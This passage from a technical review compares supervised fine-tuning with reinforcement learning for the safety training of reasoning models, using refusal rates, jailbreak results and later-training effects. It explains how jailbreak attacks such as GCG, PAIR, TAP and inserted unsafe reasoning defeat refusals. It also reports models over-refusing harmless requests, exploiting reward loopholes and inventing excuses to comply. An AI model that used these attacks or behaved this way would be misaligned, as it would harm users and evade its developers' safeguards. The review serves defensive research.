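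Building a reward that the model can't exploit is the harder job. Kim and colleagues tried several rewards and prompt mixtures after their first attempt failed. Each attempt needs another training run, because a loophole may go unnoticed until the model finds it. With SFT, a developer can read the examples before training on them, and a bad example's share of the data limits its effect on the model.

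RL doesn't always require a custom reward, though. Jia and colleagues reduced harmful answers with a general reward model that anyone can download. They didn't report needless refusals, and a developer who also checks for those may have to do more work on the reward.

OpenAI's method shows how much labour a more careful reward can involve. Under its old policy on illicit behaviour, the model was supposed to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Scoring partial answers required a new policy based on whether a response would make harm materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The new policy allows an overview of common car-theft methods but not detailed instructions. Yuan and colleagues needed two reward models to apply such distinctions, but they also used the written policies to create and filter the SFT examples, so much of this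 work would be necessary with either method.

Self-distillation needs neither finished answers nor a reward, but the instruction given to the teacher has to work. Fu and colleagues tested 30 candidate instructions before training. For each, they counted how often it changed an unsafe response into a safe one, which they call the teacher flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{prompts answered unsafely without the instruction and safely with it}}{\text{all harmful prompts tested}}.$$

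They then trained three models with three instructions each. The instructions' flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%, and on every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training. Three instructions per model is a small test, but measuring the flip rate takes little compute because it requires no training, and ThinkSafe users could do it too.

### The four costs side by side

The RL figures leave out Beacon, which also imitates reference answers.

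| Cost | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | From a gain of 3.5 points (ThinkSafe on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) to a loss of 30.9 (DirectRefusal on s1.1-32B) | From a gain of 2.0 points (GRPO on Qwen3-8B, though the untrained model's score may be too low) to a loss of 4.35 (GRPO on R1-Distill-Llama-8B) |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | From 0% (SafeChain) to 83.6% (DirectRefusal), both on Qwen3-0.6B | From 0.8% (GRPO on Qwen3-4B) to 25.6% (GRPO on R1-Distill-Llama-8B) |
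| Computing, Qwen3-0.6B on two H100s | 3.05 hours with ThinkSafe, including writing the examples | 21.3 hours with GRPO |
| Data and labour | A safe trace and answer for each prompt, a filter, and some harmless examples; 1,000 examples can be enough | Prompts labelled harmful or harmless, a scorer for each kind, and repeated runs to find loopholes; often a set of warm-up examples too |

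## How well each method holds up against jailbreaks

Four studies compare SFT with RL under jailbreak attacks. RL held up better in the studies of TARS and ReSA. In the study of Beacon, fine-tuning on a model's own refusals held up better than plain GRPO. In the study of RECAP, plain RL did much better than SFT on some attacks and worse on others.

### The main kinds of attack

Some attacks search automatically for a string of text that makes the model more likely to comply. GCG, the best known of these, uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs access to its parameters. AutoDAN searches for more natural-looking text. PAIR and TAP have a second language model rewrite the request, and TAP explores several lines of rewriting at once. PAP relies on persuasion. Attackers can also spread a request over several turns of a conversation, but the comparisons below mostly test single prompts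 and give little evidence about multi-turn attacks.

Attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adapted attacks on 12 recent defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for most of them. The attack success rates below are therefore best read as minimums. GCG, PAIR and TAP adapt to the model they attack, but on a limited budget and mostly without knowledge of how the developer trained it. If one method leads by a few points, that lead could disappear once an attacker studied the method closely.

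### TARS against fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in four ways:

- RL with a reasoning trace, which is TARS;
- RL without a trace, using the same rewards;
- SFT on traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1;
- a variant of DPO, on pairs ranked by the TARS reward.

All four used the same prompts and about the same compute. For SFT, R1 wrote eight responses to each prompt, to match the eight rollouts in RL. The researchers repeated each kind of training on five mixtures of prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful. They then attacked the models with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP, using HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. They also measured how often the models answered harmless XSTest prompts.

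TARS had the best balance of safety and compliance. On average across the four attacks, RL without reasoning also beat SFT with reasoning, so a reasoning trace alone did not make up for the weaker training method. TARS had a better balance than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger chat model, and a slightly better one than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers.

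The SFT baseline may have been weaker than necessary because its learning rate was $3\times10^{-4}$, sixty times the rate that Zhang and colleagues found best, though they worked with larger models. Kim and colleagues tried to improve the baseline by having R1 write 16 responses and keeping the eight with the highest TARS reward, and separately by doubling the number of passes through the data. Neither change made the model much harder to attack. But they concluded that the learning rate affected the results more than the examples or the amount of compute did, and the lowest rate in these extra runs was still $10^{-4}$. SFT still needs to be tested at a lower rate.

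### When an attack breaks the trace

SFT with reasoning was safer than RL without reasoning under GCG but less safe under PAIR, a reversal that the average over four attacks doesn't show. TARS was the safest under both attacks.

To see why, Kim and colleagues checked how often each attack broke the format of the trace, so that the end-of-reasoning marker never appeared. The table compares the TARS and SFT models trained on an equal mix of harmful and other prompts.

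| | TARS | SFT with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: responses with an intact trace | 68.65% | 91.85% |
| GCG: attacks defended when the trace was intact | 92.79% | 82.73% |
| PAIR: responses with an intact trace | 99.89% | 94.79% |
| PAIR: attacks defended when the trace was intact | 94.45% | 72.97% |

GCG broke nearly a third of TARS's traces but only about a twelfth of SFT's. Looking only at intact traces could therefore flatter TARS. When the trace broke, TARS still defended in 83.82% of cases and SFT in 78.90%. If those rates apply to GCG, which caused nearly all of TARS's broken traces, the overall defence rates are

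$$0.6865\times92.79\%+0.3135\times83.82\%\approx90.0\%\quad\text{for TARS,}$$

$$0.9185\times82.73\%+0.0815\times78.90\%\approx82.4\%\quad\text{for SFT.}$$

The broken traces cut TARS's lead from about 10 points to 7.6. TARS still leads because it was slightly safer with a broken trace than SFT was with an intact one. Under PAIR the gap is much wider. Even if every SFT response with a broken trace had been safe, SFT would have defended against only 74.4% of the attacks, compared with at least 94.3% for TARS.

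The way GCG works here also helps explain why SFT with reasoning beat RL without it. The search targets the first text the model writes, which is the answer in a model without a trace but the start of the trace in a reasoning model. Targeting a reasoning model's answer would take too much computing because the answer comes after more than a thousand tokens of reasoning. Some of TARS's responses contained a harmful answer where the reasoning should have been, followed by a safe final answer. The test counted these as successful defences because the judge read only the text after the trace. A reasoning model can therefore still give a safe final answer after writing a harmful one in its trace, which helps if the company hides the trace but much less if the attacker can read it.

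Kim and colleagues expect a better-aimed string attack to weaken TARS and the other models. An attacker may not need one, because *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that safety from either SFT or RL can collapse when the prompt template changes.

### Self-written refusals against plain GRPO

Chen and colleagues tested Beacon against four jailbreak attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and TAP) on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The average attack success rate was 1.33% for Beacon, about 6.6% for ThinkSafe and 11.8% for plain GRPO. If each attack was counted once per request, these rates correspond to about 16, 79 and 141 successes out of 1,200, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. In this test, SFT on the model's own refusals clearly beat plain RL.

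The attack success rates are suspiciously low. In the paper's main test, which used a fixed list of HarmBench prompts, plain GRPO left harmful-response rates of 18.8% to 32.6%, depending on the starting model. ThinkSafe left 9.1% to 40.2%, and Beacon 3.2% to 30.9%. All of these figures are higher than the same method's rate under attack, although an attack that can keep trying should do better than a fixed list. The attacks may have been allowed few attempts, or a different judge may have counted fewer answers as harmful. AutoDAN in particular looks weak, because SafeChain, which did badly in most other tests, tied with Beacon for the lowest attack success rate under it.

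WildJailbreak's disguised requests are fixed, but they allow a comparison across starting models. The table gives the harmful-response rate.

| Starting model | No safety training | GRPO | SFT on STAR-1 | SFT with ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.00% | 34.45% | 35.15% | 7.45% | 2.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.35% | 30.10% | 29.25% | 7.35% | 2.00% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.15% | 36.50% | 48.75% | 35.40% | 16.80% |
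| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.70% | 12.40% | 17.60% | 21.15% | 3.10% |

As with the average error, ThinkSafe has a large advantage over GRPO only on the Qwen3 models, so the result from the four attacks may not hold for a distilled model. Beacon had the lowest rate on all four attacks.

### Drafting an answer and then checking it

A jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request, but the answer usually reveals it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense based on this, called ReSA. The model first writes a short summary of the answer it would give, then checks the summary against safety policies, and only then answers or refuses. ReSA has an SFT version and an RL version.

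The SFT version trains on about 80,000 examples, more than half of them harmless. Most models refuse to draft harmful answers, so an uncensored model wrote those drafts. The harmful prompts include jailbreaks made with the PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer attacks. In the RL version, the model writes its own drafts, and GRPO rewards it for a safe summary, a safe final answer and the right format. On harmless prompts, it is also rewarded for not refusing.

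The table gives the share of StrongREJECT requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handled safely under different attacks, with Llama-Guard-3 as the judge.

| Attack | Before training | ReSA with SFT | ReSA with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| PAIR, built against GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 89.8% | 98.7% |
| PAIR, built against the model itself | 26.2% | 69.7% | 96.8% |
| TAP | 42.5% | 85.0% | 99.7% |
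| PAP | 64.9% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and sets it in a harmless-looking scene | 66.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% |
| Average, including two other attacks | 50.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |

A fixed test can miss many jailbreak failures, as the two PAIR rows show. Prompts built against another model succeeded against the SFT version about 10% of the time, while prompts built against the SFT version itself succeeded 30% of the time. For the RL version, the success rate rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%.

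Llama-Guard-3 also supplied the safety reward in RL, so it might favour the RL model. RL still had a lower average failure rate than SFT under two other judges: 0.4% versus 4.2% with HarmBench's classifier, and 1.7% versus 8.5% with StrongREJECT's evaluator. Results were similar on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both starting models are ordinary chat models, though, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work on a model that already writes long reasoning traces.

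The SFT model learns to write the harmful summary and catch it afterwards, so the company has to hide that part of the output. The RL reward discourages the model from writing a harmful summary at all. If the draft is already safe, there is little left for the check to catch, and much of RL's gain may come from recognising the request earlier. The comparison is therefore between two designs as well as two training methods.

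After RL, the Qwen model refused 11.2% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% after SFT. Ordinary over-refusal tests did not reveal this problem; on XSTest, the model refused 0.4% of harmless prompts after RL and 3.6% after SFT. RL seems to have taught the model to refuse prompts partly because of their style, which would frustrate people who write elaborate role-play prompts for harmless reasons.

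For SFT, the kind of example mattered more than the number. On plain requests and three attacks, the Qwen model responded safely 94% of the time after training on all 80,000 examples and 89% of the time after training on 500. After training on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without the draft and check, it responded safely only 74% of the time.

### Training from flawed reasoning

An attacker can also write the beginning of the reasoning trace on any open-weight model and through some online services. Peng and colleagues tested this by starting each trace with 200 words from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the least safe model in their study. The share of StrongREJECT requests that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B handled safely fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it fell from 95.2% to 76.7%.

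This qualifies the finding by Ri and colleagues that the start of a response largely determines whether the model will refuse. A reasoning trace can change the outcome when someone else writes part of it, even if the model rarely changes the outcome by reconsidering on its own.

RECAP targets this weakness by training a model to recover from such reasoning. The next table shows the share of safe responses under RECAP and under the SFT and DAPO baselines. Fortress is another benchmark of disguised harmful requests.

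| Starting model | Test | SFT | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | StrongREJECT | 73.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| | StrongREJECT with unsafe reasoning inserted | 57.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| | WildJailbreak | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| | Fortress | 74.3% | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | StrongREJECT | 85.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| | StrongREJECT with unsafe reasoning inserted | 59.1% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
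| | WildJailbreak | 70.0% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| | Fortress | 74.5% | 67.9% | 80.2% |

Plain RL did far better than SFT on undisguised requests, with or without the inserted reasoning. Its lead on WildJailbreak was small for one model and moderate for the other, and it scored five to seven points below SFT on Fortress. A developer who tested only undisguised requests would have concluded that RL was much safer overall. SFT on STAR-1 scored even higher on Fortress, at 78.5% and 79.1%, which put it within about a point of RECAP on the larger model.

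The table also shows that most of RECAP's 12.3% average gain over DAPO on direct requests comes from the test with inserted reasoning. On the unaltered StrongREJECT requests, RECAP was three points better on one model and no better on the other. Its average gain of 21.0% on the two jailbreak benchmarks is more useful evidence, because those tests had no inserted reasoning.

The method works only if the inserted reasoning is unsafe. When the researchers inserted safe reasoning into the training prompts, the model did worse than with ordinary DAPO, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. They also found that the method works best when about half of the harmful prompts include inserted reasoning. If all of them do, the model gets no practice at starting a safe trace itself.

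Peng and colleagues tried further attacks on RECAP and DAPO, but not on their SFT baseline. When they replaced the entire reasoning trace, the distilled Llama model was safe 98.1% of the time after RECAP and 70.3% after DAPO. Three rounds of resetting the reasoning lowered the rate from 98.7% to 97.4% for RECAP and from 79.2% to 69.7% for DAPO. These attacks reuse prepared reasoning and don't search for whatever would defeat RECAP, although the paper calls them adaptive. GCG, which does search, succeeded 12% of the time against RECAP and 29% against DAPO. Requests disguised as programming tasks succeeded 15% to 21% of the time against RECAP and 37% to 48% against DAPO.

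### How the training objective changes refusal inside the model

Two models can refuse equally often but fail under different attacks if they compute the refusal differently. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) looked for such differences in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained the base models with SFT on plain answers, SFT on answers with reasoning, or ORPO, a preference method like DPO. They left out online RL methods such as GRPO because the data changes during training, which would have made a matched comparison impossible. Their results therefore don't show what GRPO does inside a model.

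In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. The second is the same rate on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, some plain and the rest disguised in six standard ways. The third is the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.8% / 34.3% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 31.0% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 7.4% / 62.4% |
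| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% / 6.7% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 7.9% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 1.2% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 0.0% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 3.8% / 32.0% |

Adding reasoning to the examples helped greatly with the StrongREJECT prompts, at least on Llama and Gemma, but barely helped with WildJailbreak's more varied ones. ORPO was much safer on WildJailbreak. As with CPO, this could be because it learns from bad responses. But the training data also differed. SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts built from safety data, apparently without the harmless set.

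Nguyen and colleagues compared the models internally by measuring each one's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

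They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affect refusal. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was a single attention head, which worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, it was an MLP, a block that processes each position in the text separately. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs after all three kinds of training, so the components that affect refusal depend on the model's architecture as well as the training objective.

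These patterns roughly match the attacks that worked. After plain SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role play and similar changes of framing. The researchers attribute this to attention heads that respond to particular wording. Qwen resisted those attacks better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests. With only three models, the link could easily be a coincidence. Gemma's SFT model also fits the explanation poorly, because its effects were spread evenly across components.

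The nearest evidence for online RL comes from TARS. Kim and colleagues compared how their trained models represented GCG attack prompts and harmless XSTest prompts before generating any reasoning. TARS separated the two groups by a wider margin than SFT, DPO or RL without reasoning, which suggests that training a model to reason with RL also changes how it represents the prompt. But the researchers measured the margin after compressing the representations to two dimensions, which can distort distances. GCG prompts also contain odd strings, so a model could separate the groups by detecting those strings rather than by recognising harmful requests.

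## How well each method carries over to new prompts, formats and later training

A safety-trained model can produce harmful outputs without a jailbreak when conditions differ from those in training. A user may ask for a kind of harm the training prompts didn't cover, or write in a language they didn't include. Software may send the model its messages in a different format. Another team may later train the model on something else, such as mathematics. The best-known evidence that RL handles such changes better than SFT comes from games, navigation and school subjects rather than safety.

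### The general case for RL

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and tested it on each with a changed rule. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model used compass directions in training and relative ones, such as "left", in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table gives accuracy under the new rule.

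| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The SFT model's accuracy of 1.3% probably means that it kept giving compass directions regardless of the prompt. Chu and colleagues used SFT before RL and found that RL needed this step to keep the output format stable. They ran no safety tests. A comparable safety experiment would train a model under one written policy and test it under another.

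The choice of training examples may explain part of the gap between RL and SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that accept images, proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the SFT data.

A second argument for RL is that it causes less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They used the same prompts for SFT and GRPO and tried dozens of settings, then tested older skills such as general knowledge, common sense and programming. At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their older skills, while the SFT models lost far more, especially after training on mathematics.

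How much the model forgot depended on how far it had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, measured as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ on the new task's prompts. In a small image-classification experiment, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models, it explained 71%.

When a question has several equally good answers, RL reinforces the ones the model already tends to write, while SFT pulls it towards whichever one is in the dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 or 0, RL converges to the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that if a model can represent two distributions, it can also represent any mixture of them, which isn't true of real networks. It also measures closeness by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$, whereas the best predictor of forgetting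 was the KL divergence in the other direction, although the proof's version predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment (93%).

SFT can gain the same advantage if its examples are close to what the model would write. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from the current model and trained it only on the correct ones, the model forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. A preference method that learned from another model's bad answers behaved like ordinary SFT. Ordinary SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. These results are consistent with ThinkSafe's small loss of reasoning ability.

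These results are good evidence that RL can teach a new skill with little damage to older ones. However, the older skills tested did not include refusing harmful requests, so applying the results to guardrails is an extrapolation.

### Unfamiliar harms, languages and conversations

The earlier comparisons of SFT and RL mostly used test prompts that were absent from training, but many asked for the same kinds of harm as the training prompts. Jia and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing new kinds of harm, because AIR-Bench covers far more categories than their STAR-1 training prompts. RL's lead over SFT was larger on AIR-Bench than on AttaQ, which could be because RL generalises better or because it makes models more likely to refuse everything.

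A direct test would remove one category, such as fraud, from the training prompts for both methods, then compare the models on fraud. None of the comparisons above used this design, so they can't show which method handles a new kind of harm better.

There is even less evidence on how the methods carry over to other languages. Yong and Bach tested mainly in English and describe generalisation across languages as unexplored for self-jailbreaking, in which a model generates an excuse to comply. They cite earlier work in which preference tuning against toxic text carried over to other languages. That is encouraging, but preference tuning is neither SFT nor online RL, and producing less toxic text is a different task from refusing a request for a harmful plan.

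In a conversation, a harmful purpose may become clear only after several innocent-looking messages. STAR-1 and TARS train on single prompts. Adding conversations to SFT means writing examples in which the model stops helping after several turns. RL needs a simulated user and a reward that accounts for what the model has already revealed. The studies above don't compare the two methods on such conversations.

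### When the prompt template is missing

Chat models usually receive messages inside a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the template out, and badly configured software can do so by accident. *DeShortcut-Align*, from September 2026, tests whether models stay safe without the template by giving them the same harmful requests with and without it. The tests use disguised requests from WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT requests rewritten by two jailbreak methods, and harmful messages from real conversations.

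Each cell below gives, in order, the average share of safe responses with the template, the same share without it, and the average share of harmless requests refused over three tests. The last two rows show results with the researchers' remedy added.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% / 45.2% / 1.7% | 60.9% / 62.2% / 3.0% | 70.8% / 57.0% / 12.3% |
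| SFT | 90.2% / 77.4% / 48.7% | 95.4% / 87.8% / 45.0% | 94.8% / 79.0% / 43.0% |
| GRPO | 99.9% / 93.4% / 74.3% | 99.5% / 87.9% / 42.3% | 99.6% / 86.1% / 34.0% |
| SFT with remedy | 86.1% / 82.5% / 33.7% | 88.6% / 84.7% / 22.7% | 88.1% / 75.2% / 27.7% |
| GRPO with remedy | 97.1% / 93.4% / 31.0% | 95.0% / 91.3% / 20.3% | 98.3% / 92.9% / 18.7% |

Removing the template made models trained with either method less safe. SFT lost more safety on the 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO lost more on the 14-billion-parameter one, so neither method was consistently more fragile. Qwen3-4B lost almost 14 points without the template even before this training, so the training may not be the cause of its drop. Most of the safety gain remained in every case.

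GRPO was at least as safe as SFT without the template, though its lead on the 14-billion-parameter model was only a tenth of a point. The two methods trained on different harmful prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The 7-billion-parameter GRPO model also refused nearly three-quarters of harmless requests, and indiscriminate refusal should carry over easily to a new format.

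The researchers think the models learned to rely on superficial cues. If most training prompts are harmful and all of them use the template, the template becomes a sign that refusing will be rewarded. During one GRPO run, the gap between results with and without the template widened over the first 40 steps while the reward rose quickly. From about step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed but over-refusal kept rising, which suggests the model had begun to react to alarming words. After step 100, the reward was close to its maximum and the model had little left to learn from.

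The remedy has three steps:

1. Mask each word of a harmful prompt in turn and measure how much the probability of the refusal changes. This finds the words that trigger refusals.
2. Have GPT-4o write harmless requests containing those words, and add them to the training prompts.
3. Train the model to give the same safe response when it can't see the template.

For SFT, the third step adds a term to the loss on each harmful prompt:

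$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{hidden}}),$$

where $x_{\text{hidden}}$ is the prompt with the template masked from the model's attention and $\alpha$ sets the weight. In RL, the extra term applies only to rollouts that the judge has scored as safe.

The harmless requests and the hidden template address different problems. With GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, adding only the harmless requests cut over-refusal from 74.3% to 28.7%, but the loss from removing the template grew from 6.5 points to 12.9. Hiding the template without adding the requests cut that loss to 2.6 points but lowered over-refusal only to 70.0%.

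A smaller loss of safety when the template is removed doesn't always mean the model is safer. With SFT, the remedy made the 14-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-4B less safe both with and without the template, and the gap shrank because safety with the template fell further. The remedy worked better with GRPO, where the models were as safe or safer without the template and refused far fewer harmless requests. The test removes exactly what the training hides, so it gives little evidence of how the models would handle other changes, such as a different template or a request placed inside a long document.

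### Self-jailbreaking after harmless training

Later training can weaken refusals even if its data contains nothing harmful. In self-jailbreaking, for example, a model trained on such data makes excuses in its reasoning for complying with harmful requests. This differs from ordinary forgetting because the models could still recognise the requests as harmful. To test the effect of these excuses, Yong and Bach paused s1.1-7B whenever it wrote one and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. Across 102 examples, the original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences changed each by 0.2 or less. The excuses therefore alter the model's internal state, though this experiment alone doesn't show how often removing them would change the final answer.

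The damage was easy to prevent. Yong and Bach started again from the original Qwen chat model and mixed 50 STAR-1 examples into the thousand reasoning examples. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway. A team that fine-tunes someone else's model can therefore do a lot with a small amount of safety data, regardless of its views on SFT and RL.

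### A study in which RL kept the guardrails

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, November 2025), an Amazon study, reported that later SFT erodes guardrails but later RL does not. The RL used verifiable rewards, meaning a program checks whether the answer to a math or programming problem is correct.

They also give a theorem. It treats a response as the result of choosing one reasoning path $r$ from a fixed list. For a given prompt, each path has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe. Training changes only how often the model takes each path. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies each path's original probability by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The change in the average chance of a safe response is then

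$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with both quantities taken over the original model's paths. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

The theorem depends mostly on the independence assumption, which would fail wherever complying earns more reward than refusing. The proof also optimises each prompt separately, which assumes that training on algebra cannot affect the response to a request for a theft plan. In a real network, the same parameters handle both, and the KL penalty covers only the training prompts. The theorem therefore does not account for the kind of spillover that Yong and Bach observed.

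When independence fails, Cho and colleagues bound the change in safety by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance between the new and old policies. This bound is often too loose to help. Suppose a quarter of the original probability is on paths that always succeed and the rest is on paths that always fail. With the very small penalties used in the experiments ($\beta$ of 0.001 or less), the best policy takes only the successful paths. Then $\chi^2=3$ and the bound is about 1.73, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

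The researchers tested models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, before and after later training. The table shows the share of responses that HarmBench's classifier labeled harmful, pooled across the five collections.

| Starting model | Before | Later training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% | RL on mathematics | 16.9% |
| | | RL on programming | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% | RL on mathematics | 13.8% |
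| | | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 25.0% |
| | | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before chat training | 26.0% | RL on mathematics | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.8% | RL on mathematics, with GRPO | 51.0% |
| | | RL on mathematics, with REINFORCE++ | 39.4% |

RL did much less damage than SFT in this study, but harmful answers still became more common in four of the six RL runs. In the published averages, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The fall after RL comes entirely from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had few guardrails to lose. In the other four runs, the rate rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. The largest rise was on the 32-billion-parameter model, where the rate on the biggest collection of prompts went from 9.9% to 15.7%.

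### Method, data or starting model?

Both studies found that SFT on reasoning examples weakens refusals, so their findings differ only on RL. Yong and Bach tested two models that their developers had trained with RL alone, and both gave harmful answers to at least 60% of requests.

The starting model explains at least one of these cases. Yong and Bach note in a footnote that Nvidia built Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B from a distilled R1 model. They compared it with an earlier chat model in its lineage, so the measured loss includes the effect of the distillation. For the other model, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, they list the starting model only as "Qwen3". If that was the version without chat training, RL had little refusal behaviour to erode. Cho and colleagues, by contrast, started three of their RL runs from chat models that already refused most harmful requests.

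The RL and SFT models also learned different amounts. On AIME24, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 13.3% to 16.7% after RL, which is one more problem out of 30, while the SFT versions reached 53.3% and 60.0%. On GSM8K, the RL model went from 95.5% to 95.6%. When nearly every rollout is correct, RL changes the model very little, and a model that has hardly changed can be expected to keep its guardrails. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the methods at equal accuracy on the new task.

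The training data differed too. Cho and colleagues downloaded two existing SFT models, both trained on long reasoning traces written by stronger models. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of SFT with the effect of training on unfamiliar text, which was enough to cause forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

The prompt format may have favoured RL in Cho and colleagues' tests, which gave every model a bare prompt ending in "Let's think step by step" instead of its normal chat template. They had trained their own RL models with this prompt, but s1.1 and OpenThinker were trained without it. DeShortcut-Align's results show that omitting the template alone can lower a model's safety score by several points.

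So the starting model and the amount of training can account for much of the conflict, and neither study shows that RL itself protects guardrails. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one chat model on the same mathematics problems, one with SFT and one with RL, and stop both at the same accuracy. A third copy, fine-tuned on the RL model's solutions, would show whether any remaining difference came from the algorithm or the training text.

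### Bias, toxicity and other behaviour after reasoning training

Kini and colleagues studied more than refusals. They compared chat models with reasoning models grouped by training method, but tested refusal of harmful requests only on the distilled reasoning models. The KL figures in the table are for models with 1.5 billion parameters and measure distance from the chat model.

| Measure | Chat models | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
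|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| KL divergence on toxicity prompts | – | 474 | 346 | 357 |
| KL divergence on moral questions | – | 410 | 19 | 27 |

The SFT models were the most toxic and refused the most moral questions, while the GRPO models gave the most stereotyped responses. A developer who tested only for toxicity would therefore prefer RL to SFT, but testing only for stereotyping would reverse that preference.

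The KL figures partly support the argument from RL's Razor. SFT moved the model furthest, and its behaviour changed most on the moral questions. But on the toxicity prompts, distillation moved the model slightly further than GRPO did, yet raised toxicity much less. Distance from the starting model doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. The figures also add up differences over a whole response, so long reasoning traces tend to increase them.

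The KL figures labeled "GRPO" have the same problem as Nemotron's. They come from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, whose developers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model in the distillation column. That may be why the two columns are so close. Comparing DeepScaleR with the distilled model would isolate the effect of RL.

### Whether safety learned through RL lasts longer

All of these studies vary the method of the later training, but a developer choosing how to do the safety training needs to know whether refusals learned through RL survive later changes better than refusals learned through SFT. The closest evidence is about other skills. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They then merged the copies in pairs by combining their parameters, which disturbs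 what each copy has learned.

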